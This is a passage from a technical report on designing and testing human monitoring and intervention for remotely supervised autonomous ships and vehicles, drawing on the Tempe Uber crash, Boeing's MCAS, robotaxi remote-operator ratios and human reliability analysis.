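An analyst can credit an operator as a safeguard only if the operator would notice the problem. Many requirements leave this open by asking the operator only to "monitor". *Safety Analysis of Human Machine Interactions* (Hasbullah and Theotokatos, 2025), which applies STPA to a ship controlled from shore, says the operator "must continually watch interface feedback" and includes a constraint to "provide adequate real time and timely feedback". Neither statement specifies what the operator should see in the feedback, or how late is too late, so no test could show that a design fails to meet them.

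### From "monitor" to a testable requirement

A testable monitoring requirement specifies what the operator must detect, from which signals, how soon, how often to check, and how many other tasks the operator has at the same time. The time limit can be calculated from the distance available for stopping. Suppose a cargo ship is 600 metres from the quay and moving at 7 knots, a faulty sensor shows 4 knots, and the independent speed monitor has failed, so no alarm sounds. The ship needs 324 metres to stop, which leaves 276 metres, or about 77 seconds at that speed, before it must begin braking. If taking control uses 30 of those seconds, the operator has 47 seconds to notice that something is wrong.

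| Question | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| What must the operator detect? | The ship is at least 2 knots above the harbour limit, and no alarm has sounded |
| From which signals? | The growing gap on the chart between the ship's actual position and its expected one, and the camera view of the quay |
| How soon? | Within 40 seconds |
| How often must the operator check? | At least every 30 seconds, which leaves 10 seconds to recognise the problem |
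| Among which other tasks? | One radio conversation with the harbour master, and no other ship |

Testers can introduce this fault in a simulator without warning and count how many operators notice it in time. They should do so after a long uneventful period, because an operator who has just sat down and expects a test will be unusually alert.

A requirement this precise raises an objection that Bainbridge made in 1983. If a computer can work out and display the correct values, it should also be able to compare them with the actual ones and sound an alarm. Software could measure the gap on the chart more reliably than a person, so the designer should automate that check first. The operator is more useful for things that software cannot reliably recognise, such as a kayak in the camera picture or people on the quay waving at the ship. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive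 Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* distinguishes situations that only the operator detects from those that both the operator and the system miss. Designers can test the first kind too, by adding a kayak to the simulated camera picture.

### Why attention fails

Experiments on vigilance began with radar operators in the Second World War. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Citing his work, Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators therefore need an alarm to detect rare events. But someone also has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators do not check equipment closely when it has worked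 well for a long time.

"Cannot" is too strong, because Mackworth found a decline in performance, not a complete failure, on a task duller than watching a ship. The half-hour limit is still a useful warning. A ship doing 5 knots covers the last two nautical miles to its berth in 24 minutes, so one person might plausibly watch a whole arrival, but nobody could watch an ocean crossing in the same way. *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024) draws a similar distinction for cars, accepting a driver as a monitor during a short manoeuvre such as parking, but not during ordinary driving.

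An operator who is not controlling a process also knows less about it. According to Bainbridge, people who control a plant by hand keep in mind the results of their own predictions and decisions about it rather than the raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build up, so some operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no such preparation. The problem may be worse for operators who control ships from shore. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support* cites a 2018 model in which remote operators were significantly more likely than operators of conventional ships to lose adequate situation awareness.

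Frizell and Weir add that automation tends to fail at short notice and in complex situations, when an unprepared person is least able to help. The operator may first have to find out which part of the system needs attention. They advise warship designers to avoid any role in which a person stands by to step in when the automation fails. They base their case on reasoning about situation awareness rather than on an experiment, and they acknowledge that planned handovers are more feasible.

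Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of the cargo ship's thrusters gradually loses power, the navigation system can keep the speed correct by commanding more thrust until no more is available. An operator who watches only the speed will see nothing unusual until then. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual changes and fail obviously. For the ship, this suggests displaying the commanded thrust next to the thrust normally needed.

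Reliable automation makes over-reliance more likely. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviewed the research and found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Studies of air traffic control, industrial monitoring, aircraft accidents and a ship's grounding all contained evidence of this complacency.

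Asking operators whether they trust a system does not reveal whether they rely on it too much. In one maritime simulator study in the *Review of Explainable Decision Support*, 82.5% of cadets and 66.6% of experienced navigators reported only slight trust, but many kept relying on compromised systems in the first simulations. This was partly because instructors had set up the simulator and trainees rarely questioned the settings. Trusting an instructor's settings is reasonable in a classroom, so the study may overstate how trusting navigators would be at sea. However, a remote operator also works with equipment that someone else has set up.

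Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, judged Bainbridge's concerns to be as relevant to self-driving vehicles as they had been to the process plants of 1983. A fatal crash in 2018 involved several of those concerns.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one operator, who sat in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, the company expected her to watch the road and the driving system, keep her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency.

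The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and nothing on it needed her input during the last 19 minutes. The car's records and an inward-facing camera show what happened in the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
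| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she was crossing. The company had added the one-second delay for fear that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the company relied on the operator to recognise the hazard without help.

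The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, and could still have stopped if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. A designer could have used figures like these to set a limit on how long the operator may look away. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, so any one of the seven could have used up the whole 1.9 seconds.

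For 34% of the time the car was moving, the operator was looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data did not support this.

The company could have discovered such behaviour earlier, because its cars had cameras facing the operators. But managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings, although she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

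About five months before the crash, the company had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had recorded unusual events on a laptop. The tablet made recording simpler, so the company gave the job to the driver, who now had to look away from the road to do it. The change also removed someone who might have seen the pedestrian or told the driver to put her phone away.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, and the company's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. It described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That explanation is only partly convincing, because streaming a show for an entire trip is a deliberate breach of the rules, and a bored but conscientious operator might have looked up in time. But a designer has to plan for both kinds of operator,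 and the company already knew from the 18 earlier cases that some of its operators used their phones.

When testing resumed that December, the company again put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB concluded that the second person and the camera "begin to address" the lack of oversight. The camera could enforce a limit on glances away from the road, but it could not detect whether a driver looking at the road had noticed a pedestrian.

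### Helping the operator notice

**Transparency displays** show what the automation is doing, why, and how certain it is. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support*, which covers 100 studies of ship automation published between 2015 and March 2025, found that extra layers of transparency do not consistently improve situation awareness and can add to the operator's workload. It also found that explanations improve understanding more reliably than they improve trust.

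Some individual displays helped in simulators. In one, spoken prompts about the situation improved novice navigators' awareness and decisions. In another, an operator who had a camera view as well as radar slowed down before turning sharply to avoid a ship, a safer manoeuvre than the same operator had chosen with radar alone. That result comes from a single operator, and many of the other displays in the review are concepts or prototypes. The review found little evidence from ships in operation. It proposes adjusting the amount of explanation to the risk and the operator's workload, but this design has not been tested.

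**Alert management** has to balance warning too late against warning too often. The Tempe car gave its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, but the test car's developer had switched it off to avoid interference between radars. According to the NTSB, the developer removed the one-second delay after the crash and reported no increase in false emergencies. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

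Too many warnings cause a different problem. Bainbridge thought operators might need "alarms on alarms" for rare events, but warned that large numbers of flashing red lights would confuse them. She suggested that software analyse the alarms before displaying them. For example, if a power failure on the cargo ship stops a thruster, a radar and a camera, the display should show the power failure at the top instead of three separate alarms. In a survey in the *Review of Explainable Decision Support*, 17 of 32 participants wanted better tracking of how close other ships would come, so that collision warnings could start earlier. This shows demand for earlier warnings, but not that operators would respond to them better.

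Engagement tasks give the operator something to do while the automation works. The classic example is writing readings in a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also rejected making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In a study she cites, operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

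Her preferred suggestion was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. Operators may welcome this, since she knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. On the ship, a designer could have the operator predict the speed at the next buoy before the display shows it, which takes more thought than copying a number. But the task must not compete with the monitoring it is meant to support, as recording events did in Tempe.

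In **passive supervision**, the operator waits for the system to request help instead of watching it for long hours. Waymo's remote agents work this way. They answer requests from the car, which may reject their advice, according to a company statement in Futurism's *Here's How Many Remote Operators Waymo Has Per Self-Driving Taxi*. This works only if the car detects that it needs help. The Tempe car detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for a remote operator to help.

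A remote agent who advises a car still has to notice what is happening around it. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. All seven companies the senator questioned had said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident shows that a car's ability to reject advice is not a complete safeguard, though one case does not establish how often such failures happen.

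The agent's picture is also slightly out of date. The companies that answered reported average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. In 300 milliseconds, a car at 45 mph travels 6 metres, while the cargo ship at 5 knots travels less than one. A requirement for how fresh the data must be should therefore depend on the vehicle's speed.

### How many ships one operator can watch

Researchers who study people controlling several robots use a simple formula for fan-out, the largest number of robots one person can handle. The formula uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator needs to deal with it before moving on.

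Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a ship can be left alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the operator can deal with five others in the meantime. The fan-out is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. This leaves no time for breaks or for remembering what each ship was doing. If the operator needs an extra minute to reorient after each switch, the interaction time rises to 5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 20 / 5 + 1 = 5.

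In the "six-ships concept" described in the *Review of Explainable Decision Support*, one operator supervises six ships in open sea with little traffic and spends about 10 minutes on each, so every ship is inspected once an hour. The formula again gives a fan-out of 50 / 10 + 1 = 6. But a fault that causes no alarm could go unnoticed for 50 minutes, compared with 20 in the first case, so systems with the same fan-out can have very different detection times. The review also reports that current interfaces make it hard to monitor even one uncrewed ship effectively.

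The formula for how many ships one operator can monitor can be badly misleading in a harbour, because it uses average times and assumes that the ships take turns needing attention. Under the requirement to check each ship every 30 seconds, with each check taking 10 seconds, it gives 30 / 10 + 1 = 4 ships. But if one ship needs four minutes of help, the operator leaves the other three unchecked for that time, which is eight times the limit.

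Several ships can need the operator at once even when their problems are unrelated. Suppose each ship needs attention for 4 minutes out of every 24, at random times. The chance that at least two need it at any given moment is about 26% with six ships and about 7% with three. If fog or a failed link affects all six at once, the last ship has to wait 20 minutes while the operator deals with the other five. Thieme and colleagues also warn that more automation may leave the operator with fewer but more demanding tasks, so the interaction time for a rare problem may be much longer than average.

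Robotaxi companies use much higher ratios than six vehicles per operator. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. If a request takes one minute, the formula implies that each car must go at least 42 minutes between requests. The true ratio is probably lower, because some cars are parked or charging. According to Human Progress (2026), Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. The Waymo and Chinese ratios are not directly comparable, because a safety operator who watches three cars has a different job from an agent who answers questions.

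Outsiders cannot check whether such ratios are safe. All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how often their remote staff intervene, and without that figure nobody else can calculate the neglect time.

Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals on the Saturday of the San Francisco blackout in December 2025, which suggests that most did not need much help. But the requests for help they did send came close together and created a backlog. As an illustration, if 840 cars asked 70 agents for help at once, each agent would have 12 requests. At one minute per request, the last cars would wait 11 minutes for an agent.

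According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. At least three of its cars obstructed emergency crews, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

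Adding agents would have shortened the queue, but the order of the answers matters too. Because some stuck cars were blocking others, as Stanford CIS noted, answering requests in the order they arrived could have left a street blocked. A remote operations centre for ships needs a similar rule. An illustrative requirement would be:

*MON-1: If more ships need attention than there are free operators, the centre shall rank them by the time left before each becomes unsafe, and shall order every ship that an operator cannot reach in that time into a fallback state.*

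The centre can meet this requirement only if the harbour has enough room for all of those ships to wait.

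## Intervention: time, authority and how far to rely on the operator

Ranking ships by how soon each becomes unsafe helps only if an operator can still act in time. After noticing a problem, the operator has to understand it, decide what to do and get a command to the ship. Designers call the time available for this the time budget and can estimate it before building anything.

### A budget of 54 seconds

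Suppose the crewless cargo ship is moving up the harbour channel at 5 knots (about 2.6 metres per second). Its navigation system detects something in the water 200 metres ahead but cannot classify it as a drifting barge or a patch of weed, so it refers the decision to the operator. An emergency stop, with the thrusters at full power, takes 60 metres. The ship can therefore travel 140 metres, or about 54 seconds, before it must start braking. The times in the table are illustrative.

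| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| The navigation system detects the object and sends an alarm | 5 s | 5 s |
| The alarm and video reach the operator | 1 s | 6 s |
| The operator notices the alarm and finds the right ship | 3 s | 9 s |
| The operator works out what the object is | 14 s | 23 s |
| The operator decides to stop | 6 s | 29 s |
| The operator takes the joystick and orders the stop | 5 s | 34 s |
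| The command reaches the ship | 1 s | 35 s |
| The thrusters respond | 3 s | 38 s |

This leaves 16 seconds to spare. If the operator first spends 15 seconds finishing a conversation with the harbour master, only 1 second is left.

The budget depends heavily on how hard the ship can brake. At the gentler rate assumed for routine slowing, it needs 165 metres to stop, so it can travel only 35 metres before braking. It covers that distance in less than 14 seconds, but the operator's own steps take 28.

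One solution is for the ship to start braking before it requests a decision from the operator. If it immediately starts slowing to 2 knots, even at the gentler rate, the operator has about 111 seconds before the ship must begin its final stop. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) proposes a similar approach with an AI model that interprets camera images. After an alert, the model suggests one cautious manoeuvre, or none, with a brief reason, and the operator can override it immediately. The drawback of braking first is that the ship will sometimes slow down for weed, which may be a nuisance to the ships behind it.

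### How long people take to respond

Car drivers are the best-studied group. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to brake, steer or press a button when they have to take over. The first two rows of the table show how much the averages vary, using examples the paper cites. The standard deviation (SD) measures how much individual times differ from the average. The last two rows come from a survey of ships' masters.

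| Who | Situation | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car drivers | Braking for an obvious red stop sign | 0.87 s | SD 0.24 s |
| Car drivers | Taking over during a 60-second countdown | 19.8 s | SD 9.3 s |
| Ships' masters | Emergency call to the bridge | 2.9 min | Up to 10 min |
| Ships' masters | Routine call to the bridge | 6.1 min | Up to 30 min |

If the countdown times followed a bell curve, about 1 driver in 20 would need more than 35 seconds. The real proportion may be higher, because response times usually include a few very slow ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average and spread of response times rise together, so situations that slow drivers down also make them less predictable.

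Drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In an earlier review, drivers with 3 seconds available took over in 1.14 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 3.04 seconds. These times partly reflect how urgent the situation seemed, so they do not measure a fixed human ability. A driver who grabs the wheel in one second may not yet understand what is on the road. Almost all the studies also used simulators, where a slow response cannot injure anyone.

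There is much less evidence about remote operators. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) tested remote drivers of a real 40-tonne truck in northeast England. They took an average of 2.9 seconds to make their first movement or spoken response when they had been watching the truck, and 8.2 seconds when they had been reading on a tablet. The truck stopped before handing over control, so the extra 5.3 seconds only delayed it, but the cargo ship would travel another 14 metres in that time.

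*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the harbour example. In a simulator, 32 people each dealt with two critical events, one that the automation detected and one that they had to detect themselves. They performed worse when they had 20 seconds instead of 60, when they supervised three vessels instead of one, and when they had no decision support. Experienced navigators did no better overall than video gamers. A 30-minute wait bored participants more than a 5-minute wait but had only minor effects on their performance, although a remote operator's shift would last much longer.

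In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 masters about times when a junior officer called them to the bridge. From the master's point of view, the ship has been running itself until the call comes. In their most stressful cases, the masters estimated that they had 8.1 minutes to act and needed 3.1 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation. More experienced masters did not report faster times.

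In three minutes at 5 knots, the cargo ship would travel about 460 metres, far beyond the object in the channel. A remote operator at a desk should be faster than the masters, who had to get to the bridge first. But the masters had a colleague to explain the problem, while a remote operator may have only the alarms. In the 37 most stressful cases, the masters rated the officer's handover as ineffective once and the bridge alarms 11 times. They were estimating from memory, so their figures are a better guide to the scale of the problem than to exact times.

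Rules differ widely in how much time they allow for an operator to respond. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, normally requires a car to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", bringing itself to a stop. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a UK government report, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds for drivers' responses, so some drivers will miss a 10-second limit and the car must be able to cope without them. In Germany, designers of nuclear plants normally have to make automatic systems handle the first 30 minutes of an accident. Neither the 10-second nor the 30-minute figure transfers directly to a ship. As recently as 2026, *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, by Reisinger, Wilbrink and colleagues, called the difficulty of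 bringing remote drivers into a situation largely unexplored.

The spread affects where a designer should set a time limit. On the cargo ship, the link uses 2 seconds of the 30-second limit for taking control, which leaves the operator 28. Suppose the time operators need follows a bell-shaped distribution with an average of 28 seconds and a standard deviation of 10. Half will be too late, even though the average fits the limit. Extending the limit to 45 seconds would reduce this to about 1 in 15, but the ship would start braking with only 1 second left.

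### Problems that the operator may not be able to solve

Extra time does not help if the operator has no way to deal with the problem. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues, 2026) presents 105 scenarios in which an automated shuttle bus might need remote help. The scenarios came from interviews with 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham, England, held in two group sessions of about an hour. The experts, who included bus drivers, event managers and marshals, described incidents and marked them on a map of the shuttle's route.

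The researchers classified each scenario by whether the shuttle would have difficulty perceiving something, manoeuvring or making a decision. In 87 of the 105, it would have at least two of these difficulties. The most common combination was perceiving and manoeuvring, which occurred in 42 scenarios, such as when an unattended roll of carpet blocks the road. Another 28 involved all three, such as when a forklift drives towards the shuttle on the wrong side of the road.

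Medojevic and colleagues point out that a remote operator might solve some of these problems only partly and others not at all. They did not test which, but the time available is a first indication. In one scenario, a stag jumps a fence onto a road with a 15 mph limit. If it lands 20 metres ahead, a shuttle travelling at that speed reaches it in 3 seconds, about as long as the attentive truck drivers took to make their first movement. The shuttle therefore has to respond to the stag without the operator, whereas it can stop for the carpet and request help.

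Other scenarios depend on information that neither the shuttle nor its operator has. The venue's control centre often changes the direction of traffic, closes roads or suspends all transport, for instance when a member of the royal family arrives at the nearby airport. The centre has no direct link to the vehicles, so a remote operator would have to interpret temporary signs through a camera, and a phone line to the centre might help more than a better screen.

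The list covers one unusual site, and the researchers did not check whether further interviews would have added new kinds of scenario. The method would still be useful for the cargo ship, because pilots, tug crews and harbour staff know about incidents that someone stopped from becoming accidents and that are therefore missing from accident records.

### Who has control

*Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies* describes masters ashore who "intervene when necessary" if a ship's navigation system makes a wrong decision. A requirement must also specify who decides that intervention is necessary, and which command the ship follows if the operator's and the software's conflict.

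In an example by Kvinnesland and colleagues, a fixed order of priority lets commands from the individual thruster levers override those from the joystick, which in turn override those from the navigation system. The operator's commands go through separate controllers on the ship, so a faulty navigation system cannot block them.

However, a ship that always follows the operator's commands will also follow mistaken ones. If the video has frozen, the operator may see a clear channel and speed up towards a barge that the ship's sensors have detected. The designer could have the ship use the lower of the speeds commanded by the operator and the automation, unless the operator holds down a separate override button. This protects against a careless mistake but still lets the operator speed up to avoid a ferry approaching from behind.

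Less obvious parts of the system can also overrule the operator. Kvinnesland and colleagues warn that equipment may reduce its own power to avoid damage just when an emergency measure needs full power. In the harbour, a thruster's overload protection could lengthen the 60-metre emergency stop. The designer has to decide whether to risk damaging the thruster to avoid a collision, or the thruster manufacturer's choice will apply by default.

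Operators sometimes intervene when they don't need to, which can interrupt a manoeuvre that was going well. For example, an operator who sees the ship slow down without explanation may reasonably assume that something has failed. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, report that a visual alert reduced unnecessary interventions by people supervising an automated vehicle.

A time-out returns authority to the software when nobody responds in time. For example, if an electronic chart warns that the ship may run aground and the operator does not react, the navigation system can hold the ship's position. Idling the thrusters is a weaker response, because the ship then drifts and someone has to act again soon.

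Software that tries to solve the problem before alerting the operator uses up some of the time available for intervention. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes one sequence in which the system tries to recover within a set period and generate a solution. If the cargo ship spent 20 seconds on this before sending its alarm, the 38-second sequence would take 58 seconds, and the operator would be too late. The ship should therefore send the alarm when it starts trying to recover.

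Four illustrative requirements cover these points:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Taking over | INT-1: When the operator presses "take control", the ship shall follow the joystick within 2 seconds, whatever the navigation system is doing |
| Handing back | INT-2: While the link works and the operator is responding, the navigation system shall not resume control until the operator hands it back |
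| Time-out | INT-3: If the operator has not taken control within 30 seconds of an alarm, the ship shall enter its fallback state; acknowledging the alarm shall extend this limit once, by 15 seconds |
| Equipment protection | INT-4: During an emergency stop, overload protection shall warn the operator but shall not reduce thrust |

INT-3 gives an operator who is awake and working on the problem 45 seconds, while an unanswered alarm still leads to a fallback after 30 seconds. INT-3 allows only one extension because otherwise an operator could acknowledge the alarm, turn to another ship and leave the first with no time limit.

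The fallback also has to work when the link fails. MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute, studied remotely controlled ships on inland waterways and identified 11 main areas of risk. It concluded that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship has a reliable fallback, such as automatically keeping a safe position or track. By that standard, a ship with no wheelhouse crew needs a reliable automatic fallback before it can sail.

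### Crediting the operator in a risk calculation

DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a method document from the French transport ministry, says that the safety demonstration must include any remote intervention the system relies on to operate safely. Designers therefore need a way to estimate how often the operator will fail.

Human reliability analysis is the usual method for estimating how likely an operator is to fail. Analysts break the operator's job into tasks, identify how each could go wrong, and start with a basic probability of failure. They then adjust it for performance-shaping factors, conditions that affect how reliable people are, such as time pressure, stress, training and the quality of the display. Suppose a trained operator misjudges an alarm 1 time in 100 under good conditions. If having barely enough time makes failure five times as likely and stress doubles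 it again, the estimate becomes 1 in 10.

Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend this more detailed analysis for doubtful mitigations. Early in a design, they expect analysts to concentrate on technical factors such as alarms, controls and communication links. They warn designers not to use procedures and training, which come later, as an excuse for a poor design.

Analysts in the process industry usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most, even if a detailed estimate is higher. The Risk-Based Assessment Tool has a similar rule that a mitigation normally adds only one level of effectiveness, which comes from IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard. These limits protect against optimistic estimates, but they do not ensure that a particular operator will succeed even 9 times in 10.

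Suppose the cargo ship has a problem that requires intervention once every 10 years on average, or 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to deal with it 1 time in 10, and the automatic fallback then fails 1 time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the expected number of accidents is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

This is one accident in 10,000 years. But the operator and the fallback may fail for the same reason. In the harbour example, both act only after an alarm from the navigation system, so a fault that prevents the alarm disables both. If this happens in 5% of cases, those cases alone cause 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 accidents a year, about fifty times the original total.

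| Assumption | Accidents a year | About one accident in |
|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| 5% of problems disable both safeguards | 0.0051 | 200 years |
| 5% disable both, and the fallback is otherwise ten times more reliable | 0.0050 | 200 years |
| 1% of problems disable both safeguards | 0.0011 | 900 years |

Making the fallback ten times more reliable barely changes the number of accidents, while reducing the shared failures from 5% to 1% prevents most of them. A designer should therefore spend money on separating the safeguards before improving either one. In Kvinnesland and colleagues' example risk matrix, the difference between the first two rows would also raise the risk rating of a catastrophic accident from Medium to High.

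Two satellite positioning systems built to similar requirements may share a weakness even if they come from different manufacturers. Combining satellite positioning with inertial navigation gives better protection because inertial navigation works on a different principle, calculating position from the ship's own motion.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

A function called MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. False readings from a single sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

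The NTSB examined Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS in its September 2019 recommendation report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, pull back on the controls and immediately correct the aircraft's trim (the setting that holds the nose up or down). If necessary, they would then follow a memorised procedure.

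Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false sensor readings also set off a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots had to make sense of all these warnings at once while the nose kept going down.

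The NTSB found that the pilots' responses did not match Boeing's assumptions on either accident flight or on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same problem. That earlier crew eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely, so recovery was possible. But the safety assessment had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

In terms of the risk calculation, a single fault both created the emergency and weakened the safeguard against it. The NTSB recommended that Boeing consider how all the alerts and indications from a failure would affect pilots' responses, and that the US aviation regulator develop better ways to validate assumptions about those responses. A test for the cargo ship should likewise reproduce the whole failure. If a power fault disables a thruster, a radar and a camera, testing the operator with only a thruster alarm would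 make the task look easier than it is.

### Whether human error probabilities mean anything for new systems

Leveson and Thomas reject these probabilities because people do not fail at random, and the 737 MAX case supports their argument. The pilots' responses depended on which other alerts were sounding, so an average failure rate for "responding to unintended trim" would have left out the most important condition.

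Other critics accept the aim but doubt the numbers. In *InSight-R*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2025) object that human reliability analysis relies on experts to choose the possible failures and score the performance-shaping factors, so another team may get a different result. They also report that data are scarce on how people detect problems, understand them and make decisions with digital displays. This criticism comes from the nuclear industry, which has trained operators and detailed procedures. Thieme and colleagues note that average behaviour is easier to describe for such operators than for car drivers, who differ by age, experience and country. Remote ship operators may eventually resemble nuclear operators, but they are still too few for their average behaviour to be described.

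Xiao and colleagues propose replacing some expert judgement with measurements. They record what operators do in a simulated nuclear control room, then look for sequences of actions that often contain errors or take unusually long. They also use a language model to find controls with confusingly similar names, such as "Main Pump Start" and "Main Pump Shutdown". This is more objective than asking experts to rate a screen, but it requires a working interface and people to use it, and a designer still deciding whether to give each operator one ship or three may have neither.

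A design that relies on the operator assumes the operator is reliable enough, even if nobody writes down a probability of failure. Writing it down lets other people challenge it and check how much it affects the result. In the example with 5% shared failures, increasing the operator's failure rate from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10 raises the total only from 0.0051 to 0.0053 accidents a year. The designer can therefore decide to separate the safeguards without knowing the operator's exact failure rate. But showing that the ship would have less than one accident in 1,000 years would require much better evidence for every number in the calculation, including the operator's 1 in 10.

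## Checking that the operator can do the assigned job

A designer who assumes that the operator fails 1 time in 10 needs evidence that real people fail no more often than that. Equipment tests can't provide this evidence. Even if engineers show that the cargo ship's alert always sounds ashore within 2 seconds, the operator may still look at the wrong ship, misread the picture or hesitate, and the ship will hit the barge.

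Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, such as the 2-second limit. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (OECD NEA, 2021) describes validation in general as testing that a product, service or system meets its final user's operational needs. To validate a role, testers have to show that the person in it achieves the goal, in this case averting the collision.

Testing the steps of the operator's job separately does not show that the operator can do the whole job, because the operator may have to do them all while the harbour master is calling. The trials should also include approaches in which nothing is wrong. Otherwise, an operator who stops the ship at every alert would get a perfect score.

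The difference affects what researchers measure. *Risk-Aware Fault-Tolerant Multisensor Fusion for Human–Machine Decision Support in Autonomous Navigation* used records of operators' actions to evaluate transfers of control and response times, but left out workload, trust and general operator behaviour. Researchers can use such records to show that control passed to the operator on time, but can learn little from them about whether the same person could do the job for a whole shift.

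### Talking through a scenario

Designers can start looking for problems before the control centre is working. The oil and gas industry developed the Crisis Intervention and Operability (CRIOP) method for control rooms in 1990. Reviewers use checklists to compare the design with good practice, then work through critical scenarios with the people who will use the control room. At each event involving the operator, they ask what could go wrong and whether the operator would have the information to notice, decide and act.

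In *Risk Assessment in the Design phase of Maritime Autonomous Ships*, Hoem (2022) adapted the scenario part for a prototype shore control centre for milliAmpere2, a small driverless passenger ferry in Norway. Twelve people took part, including four from the design and engineering team. Because nobody yet worked as a remote operator for such a ferry, the organisers invited mariners and people from companies that work with automated vehicles and shuttle buses.

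They discussed one scenario. A partly submerged log floats into the ferry's path, and the ferry stops, holds its position and notifies the operator, who can take manual control. The group found weak points in the organisation as well as on the screen:

| Weak point | Suggested improvement |
|---|---|
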